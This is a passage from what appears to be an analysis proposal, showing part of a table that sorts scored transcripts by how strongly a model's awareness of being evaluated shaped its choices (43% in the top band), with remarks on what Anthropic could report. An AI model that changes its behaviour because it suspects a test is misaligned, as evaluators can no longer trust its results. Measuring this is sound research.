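| 2 to 5 (weak sign, or no link to a choice) | To report | To report |
| 6 to 10 (awareness shaped a choice) | 43% | To report |

The first two rows must add up to 57%. Differences between the rows wouldn't prove that awareness caused them, but Anthropic could produce the table without new runs because it has already scored the transcripts.
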